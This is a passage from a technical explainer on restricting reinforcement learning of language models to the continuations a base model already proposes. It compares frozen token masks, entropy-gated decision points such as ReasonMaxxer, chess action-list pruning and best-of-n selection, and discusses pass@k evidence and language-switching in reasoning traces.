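*Learning Natural Language Generation from Scratch* (2021) describes training a policy that could not yet write to generate questions about images, using a pre-trained model to mask the tokens it could sample. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed even with a simple synthetic language. The mask produced usable questions, while a KL penalty in its place led to questions that either had no basis in the image or degenerated as language. Top-k, top-p and a fixed probability threshold gave similar task scores,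 but top-p and the threshold, which adapt the number of allowed tokens to the distribution, produced better language than top-k. A modern policy already writes fluently before reinforcement learning, so it has less to gain from such a mask.

A frozen mask is also slower to run than a KL penalty. With a KL penalty, the reference model can score a finished rollout in one pass, whereas a frozen mask needs the frozen model's probabilities before the policy samples each token.

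The more serious drawback is that the mask limits what the policy can learn. If each token of a 1,000-token solution independently had a 0.1% chance of falling outside the mask, the policy could write that exact solution only 37% of the time, though another wording would often work. But a new method is likely to contain more tokens to which the frozen model assigns low probability, so the mask is most likely to block the solutions that reinforcement learning would need to discover.

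## Training only the choice between likely continuations

A frozen mask does little harm if reinforcement learning mostly picks among continuations that the base model already ranks highly. Several studies report that it does. This suggests a narrower kind of training, in which the base model proposes a few continuations and training changes only the choice among them. A related method allows any token but trains only the positions where the choice matters.

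If $C(s)$ is the set of continuations that the base model proposes after the text $s$, the policy is a softmax over that set:

$$\pi_\theta(c \mid s) = \frac{\exp(f_\theta(s,c))}{\sum_{c' \in C(s)} \exp(f_\theta(s,c'))}$$

Training adjusts the scores $f_\theta$. As with a frozen mask, no reward can make a foreign word more common if the base model does not generate it as a candidate.

### One problem at three scales

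A continuation can be a token, a reasoning step or a whole response. The table gives an example of each from the earlier problem, in which Maya buys 4 packs of 6 pens and gives away 9.

| Scale | The base model's candidates | Choice to reinforce | Choices per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token, after "4" | "×", "+", "packs" | "×" | One per token |
| Reasoning step | "4 × 6 = 24", "4 + 6 = 10", "6 − 9 = −3" | "4 × 6 = 24" | Two |
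| Whole response | Four solutions, ending in 15, 1, 15 and 33 | One that ends in 15 | One |

A continuation of a single token is usually too short to judge, so the reward still has to come from the final answer. A reasoning step is long enough for a checker to test its arithmetic and language before the model continues, but someone has to define where steps end. A whole response can be tested in any way, but rejecting it also discards its sound steps.

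The scale of the choice also determines how much it can change the wording. Choosing one of $n$ sampled responses makes any kind of response at most $n$ times as common, because a response must be among the samples to be chosen. If 1% of the base model's responses contain a Chinese word, choosing one of eight can raise that share to at most 7.7%, though training on the chosen responses and repeating the procedure can raise it further. When the choice is between tokens, a word in the candidate set has no such limit, just as a mask does not limit the probability of the tokens it keeps.

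### How few choices reinforcement learning changes

*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (Akgül, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) compared three base models with four versions of them trained by reinforcement learning (RL). Each base model wrote a solution to every MATH-500 problem, always taking the most probable token. At every position, the researchers recorded which token the RL model ranked highest after the same text.

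| Base model and training | Different token, in the base model's top five | Different token, outside the top five | Average rank of the new token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GRPO | 2.09% | 0.02% | 2.30 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 1.03% | 0.01% | 2.14 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, PPO | 3.96% | 0.12% | 2.39 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 2.29% | 0.02% | 2.25 |

A new token cannot rank above second in the base model's ranking, so these averages mean the RL model usually preferred the base model's second choice. The base model's entropy was 8 to 13 times as high at these positions as elsewhere. Akgül and colleagues write that the new token always came from the top five, but their figures include rare exceptions for every pair. At a rate of 0.12%, a 1,000-token response would contain about one exception.

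*On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (Cai, Cao and colleagues, 2025) compared text written by trained models with the base model's first choice at each token. RL models departed from that choice far less often than models trained by supervised fine-tuning or distillation. The departures were often opening words such as "Alright" or turning points such as "But" and "Wait".

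Both studies measure changes only in each model's most probable token, so they miss some changes that affect which language the model uses. If training raised the probability of a Chinese word from 0.01% to 10% at every position while the same English words remained most probable, the measured change would be zero, although nearly every sampled trace would contain the Chinese word.

### Borrowing the trained model's choices

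To test whether these few positions explain the gain in accuracy, Akgül and colleagues replaced the base model's token with the RL model's wherever the two differed. Accuracy then matched the RL model's exactly, but this was guaranteed because both models always take their most probable token, so the corrected text is the text the RL model would have written. Replacing tokens wherever the base model's entropy exceeded 1.2 is a better test, because this rule does not use the RL model to find the positions. It matched the RL model's accuracy for one pair of models, came close for another and clearly improved on the base model's for the other two.

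Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, avoided the circularity by sampling. Their decoder uses the RL model's top token where it differs from the base model's, and samples from the base model everywhere else. They tested Qwen3-4B-Base and a GRPO-trained version on 120 AIME problems, with 16 attempts per problem, and measured pass@1, the share of attempts that succeed.

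| Method | pass@1 |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.00% |
| Base model, forced to begin with "Alright" | 13.23% |
| The same, with the base model's own first choice where the models differ | 14.74% |
| RL model's token where the models differ | 18.44% |
| RL model | 19.32% |
| Base model, with "Wait" forced by a fixed rule | 4.48% |

Borrowing about 4% of the tokens recovered 90.5% of the gain (95% confidence interval 77% to 109%). On MATH-500, the same method recovered between 86.5% and 106.6% of the gain for three pairs of models, including a Llama pair.

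The opening word alone recovered about a third of the gain. The RL model begins its responses with "Alright", which seems to lead the base model into a more careful style. The later choices added another 5.2 points. In 38 successful responses to problems that the base model had failed 16 times, three-quarters of the replacements only changed ordinary words. Openings, pauses such as "Wait" and the prefix "Re" made up 2.6%.

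Some of the pauses clearly helped. In one solution, after 51 and 67 pairs had been added to get 118, the base model would have started a new section. The RL model produced "Wait" instead, and the base model then identified a pair it had counted twice. Inserting "Wait" whenever it was among the base model's top five tokens did not have this effect. All 282 responses with six or more of these forced insertions were wrong, although the RL model itself writes the word nearly six times per response.

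The paper's subtitle calls these replacements "a few decisions the base model would not make", while Akgül and colleagues describe the promoted token as one that "the base model was already considering". Both descriptions can be right. Four percent of a 6,200-token response is about 250 tokens. If the base model gave the RL model's token a 30% chance at each of these positions, the token would be a strong candidate every time, but the chance of picking it all 250 times would be about $10^{-131}$. The real odds of a correct solution are much better, because many of the 250 replacements only change the wording and aren't needed.

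### Why replaying choices does not show how to learn them

The RL model learned its preferences while it could sample the whole vocabulary. A policy restricted to a few candidates would have to learn the same preferences from its own rollouts, with one reward for each rollout. A token outside the set might have led to a useful line of reasoning early in training, even if the finished model rarely needs it. Rare exceptions could also matter, because if 0.02% of positions need a token outside the top five, independently of one another, about 70% of 6,000-token responses contain at least one such position.

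Finding the positions where the two models differ is easier than choosing the token to write there. Zhang, Lu and colleagues trained a classifier on the base model's confidence to find the 10% of positions where the two models' distributions differed most, and it scored at least 0.97 (chance is 0.5). But the classifier does not predict which token to write. A convincing test of this approach would restrict the candidate tokens from the first training step and compare the result with ordinary GRPO.

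### ReasonMaxxer

Akgül and colleagues' own method, ReasonMaxxer, comes closer to such a test because it learns the choices without an RL model to copy. It has five steps:

1. The frozen base model writes 20 solutions to each of 150 mathematics problems. The researchers keep 50 problems that it solves sometimes but not always, which gives 1,000 solutions.
2. An entropy gate marks a position as a decision point if the base model's entropy there exceeds a threshold $\tau$. The researchers choose $\tau$ on a small validation set, so that the gate marks the top few percent of positions.
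3. Each solution gets a normalised advantage, as in GRPO.
4. At decision points, a contrastive loss raises the probability of the written token if the solution was correct and lowers it if the solution was wrong.
5. At all other positions, a penalty with a weight of 0.2 keeps the policy close to the base model.

For the set $\mathcal{D}$ of decision points in solution $i$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t \in \mathcal{D}} A_i \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}) + 0.2 \sum_{t \notin \mathcal{D}} D_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta\right)$$

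where the code averages each sum over its tokens. Only a rank-32 LoRA adapter changes, in a single pass over the 1,000 solutions.

The next table gives average accuracy on six mathematics tests. The RL column shows the better of the public RL models that started from the same base model.

| Base model | Untrained | RL | ReasonMaxxer | Cost of RL | Cost of ReasonMaxxer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 18.2% | 28.7% | 28.2% | $200 | $4 |
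| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.1% | 48.5% | 47.2% | $6,300 | $5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 22.9% | 46.1% | 46.3% | $600 | $5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 35.3% | 43.6% | 44.0% | $103,000 | $25 |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.2% | 40.6% | 47.6% | $4,600 | $4 |

ReasonMaxxer roughly matches these models at a tiny fraction of the cost, even though the $200, $6,300 and $103,000 figures are only estimates from published training scripts. Its large lead on Qwen3-4B is doubtful because a problem with the answer format or the length limit may have lowered the RL model's scores. The RL model gained 23 points on MATH-500 but scored 5.0% on one competition test, far below the untrained model's 21.6%. Without the two competition tests on which the RL model fell below the untrained model, it averages 59.2% and ReasonMaxxer averages 57.2%.

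Much of the improvement came from training on wrong solutions. On MATH-500, the 1.5B model rose from 29.8% to 50.2% with the full loss, but only to 39.8% when trained on correct solutions alone. The reported ablations vary $\tau$ but include no run trained on every token, so they do not show how much the gate itself contributes.

ReasonMaxxer mainly restricts the positions where the policy learns. It restricts the choice of tokens less, because any token in a solution can gain or lose probability at a decision point. In the example with an English word at 90% and ten others at 1% each, the entropy is 0.56, which is below every threshold the researchers tried, so the loss holds the policy to the base model's distribution there. The solutions would not contain the Chinese word at this position either, because sampling at a temperature of 0.6 raises the English word's probability above 99%,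 and the top-p limit of 0.95 then excludes the other words.

At an uncertain position, however, a Chinese word in a correct solution gets the full advantage, whether or not it helped. This effect cannot build on itself, because the base model writes all the solutions before training starts. Raising a word's probability therefore does not make it appear more often in the training data.

### An explicit list of allowed actions

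In chess, a program can list every legal move, so a developer can control the set of choices directly. *VAM* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called verbalized action masking. The prompt contains the position, the legal moves and a list of allowed moves, and the model reasons in text before naming a move. A move that is not on the allowed list, or is in the wrong format, earns a fixed penalty.

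The list starts with all legal moves, or with a subset from the dataset. The model answers eight times, and a chess engine scores the moves. If none of the eight is the engine's best move, the trainer removes the model's chosen moves from the list and samples again, for up to four rounds. Each round forms its own GRPO group.

Suppose three popular moves share 90% of the probability and the best move has 1%. Eight attempts then have an 8% chance of finding the best move. If the trainer removes the popular moves and the model keeps its relative preferences among the rest, the best move's probability rises to 10% per attempt, and eight attempts have a 57% chance of finding it. Removing the popular moves therefore forces the policy to explore, whereas a top-k or top-p mask keeps it near its usual choices.

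Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters and tested them on 10,000 chess puzzles. With the same number of rollouts, pruning the list gave higher accuracy than ordinary GRPO at both sizes, and the 3B model with pruning was more accurate than the 7B model without it. Pruning also improved the models' moves in full games.

The list restricts only the final move, so the model can still reason in any language, or give reasons that do not support its move, without a penalty. The method also needs a complete list of actions and an evaluator that can identify the best one. Mathematics has no list of possible next steps, and Zhang, Wang and colleagues suggest generating candidates dynamically in such domains. A base model could supply them, which would be the step-level version of the proposal.

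### Choosing among whole responses

Rejection sampling can supply whole responses for supervised fine-tuning, while best-of-n selection draws $n$ responses and keeps the highest-scoring one. Both can select for language and valid reasoning as well as for the answer, because the whole trace is available. DeepSeek used some of these criteria when it filtered R1's cold-start data.

Each extra condition makes acceptable responses rarer. If 40% of responses are correct, 60% of those have valid steps and 90% of those stay in one language, the developer needs about five samples for each response kept. Hard problems can require many more. For a supervised baseline, Zhang, Wang and colleagues sampled eight answers for each of 100,000 chess positions and kept those with the right move. These made up 5.7% of the 3B model's answers and 8.9% of the 7B model's. Training on the kept answers gave worse results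 than GRPO, in puzzles and in full games.

Like GRPO, fine-tuning on selected responses reinforces any odd words in them, unless the selection tests for such words. The selector also needs information that the base model's probabilities do not supply. Zhang, Lu and colleagues tried power sampling, which draws responses in proportion to the fourth power of their probability and so favors those already likely under the base model. It added 2 to 4 points on MATH-500 but gave no consistent gain on AIME.

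### Solutions the base model never proposes

A restricted set of continuations cannot contain a solution that the base model never generates. How much this limitation matters depends on whether ordinary RL finds such solutions. Researchers study this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it within 256 attempts, so measuring pass@k at a large $k$ can detect abilities that barely affect pass@1.

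Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, found that RL-trained models score higher than their base models at pass@1, but that the base models score higher at pass@$k$ when $k$ is large. They concluded that current RLVR mainly makes a model better at sampling solutions it could already produce. If so, restricting training to likely continuations would exclude little that RLVR would otherwise have found.

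Zhang, Lu and colleagues saw nearly the same pattern in Qwen3-4B on the AIME problems.

| Attempts | Base model | RL model | RL model's token where the models differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% | 19.0% |
| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% | 41.7% |
| 128 | 52.5% | 57.1% | 61.0% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% | 67.5% |

The RL model's lead over the base model disappears at 256 attempts, but combining its choices with the base model solves more problems than using the RL model alone. Choosing at random between whole responses from the two models, with the same pass@1, reached only 61.5%. The RL model's preferences are therefore useful even on problems that it does not solve itself. However, the combined method's lead over the base model could be due to chance, because its 95% interval runs from −0.3 to 10.7 points.

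In *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025) attribute the loss of coverage to on-policy training. In their runs, pass@256 fell below the base model's after about 300 steps while pass@1 kept rising. Updates on problems that the model already solved often made correct solutions to other problems less likely. The policy seldom sampled rare correct solutions, so training did little to restore their probability. They then trained only on problems with low success rates and added a penalty based on KL(reference ‖ policy). On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, this improved pass@k throughout training. The decline that Yue and colleagues observed may therefore come from how RLVR samples solutions rather than from a limit on what models can learn from reward.

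High pass@k scores also include lucky answers. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses have a 23% chance of including the right one. Wen and colleagues (2025) therefore propose counting an answer only if the reasoning behind it is also correct. ProRL disputes Yue and colleagues' conclusion more directly and reports that prolonged training expands the range of problems a model can solve.

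The objection matters most when the choice is between whole responses. If the base model solves a problem once in a million attempts, eight samples have a 0.0008% chance of containing a solution. When the choice is between tokens, five candidates at each of 1,000 positions allow about $10^{699}$ different texts, including many solutions that the base model would practically never write. The difficulty is then finding the right combination of tokens, which ordinary RL also has to do.

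### Language and validity under these methods

Akgül and colleagues; Zhang, Lu and colleagues; and Zhang, Wang and colleagues measure accuracy or the quality of moves, but none reports how often the traces switch languages or whether their steps are valid. A trace may still switch languages when training changes only a few choices, because one foreign word at the start can lead the base model to write the rest in that language, much as "Alright" changed the style of whole responses.

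Training with ReasonMaxxer is cheap enough for a developer to test directly whether limiting training to decision points preserves the quality of the reasoning as well as the score. The developer could train one copy of a base model with ReasonMaxxer and another with GRPO, using prompts in a language other than English, and sample from both with the full vocabulary. They could then count the language switches in each model's output and check the steps behind correct answers.
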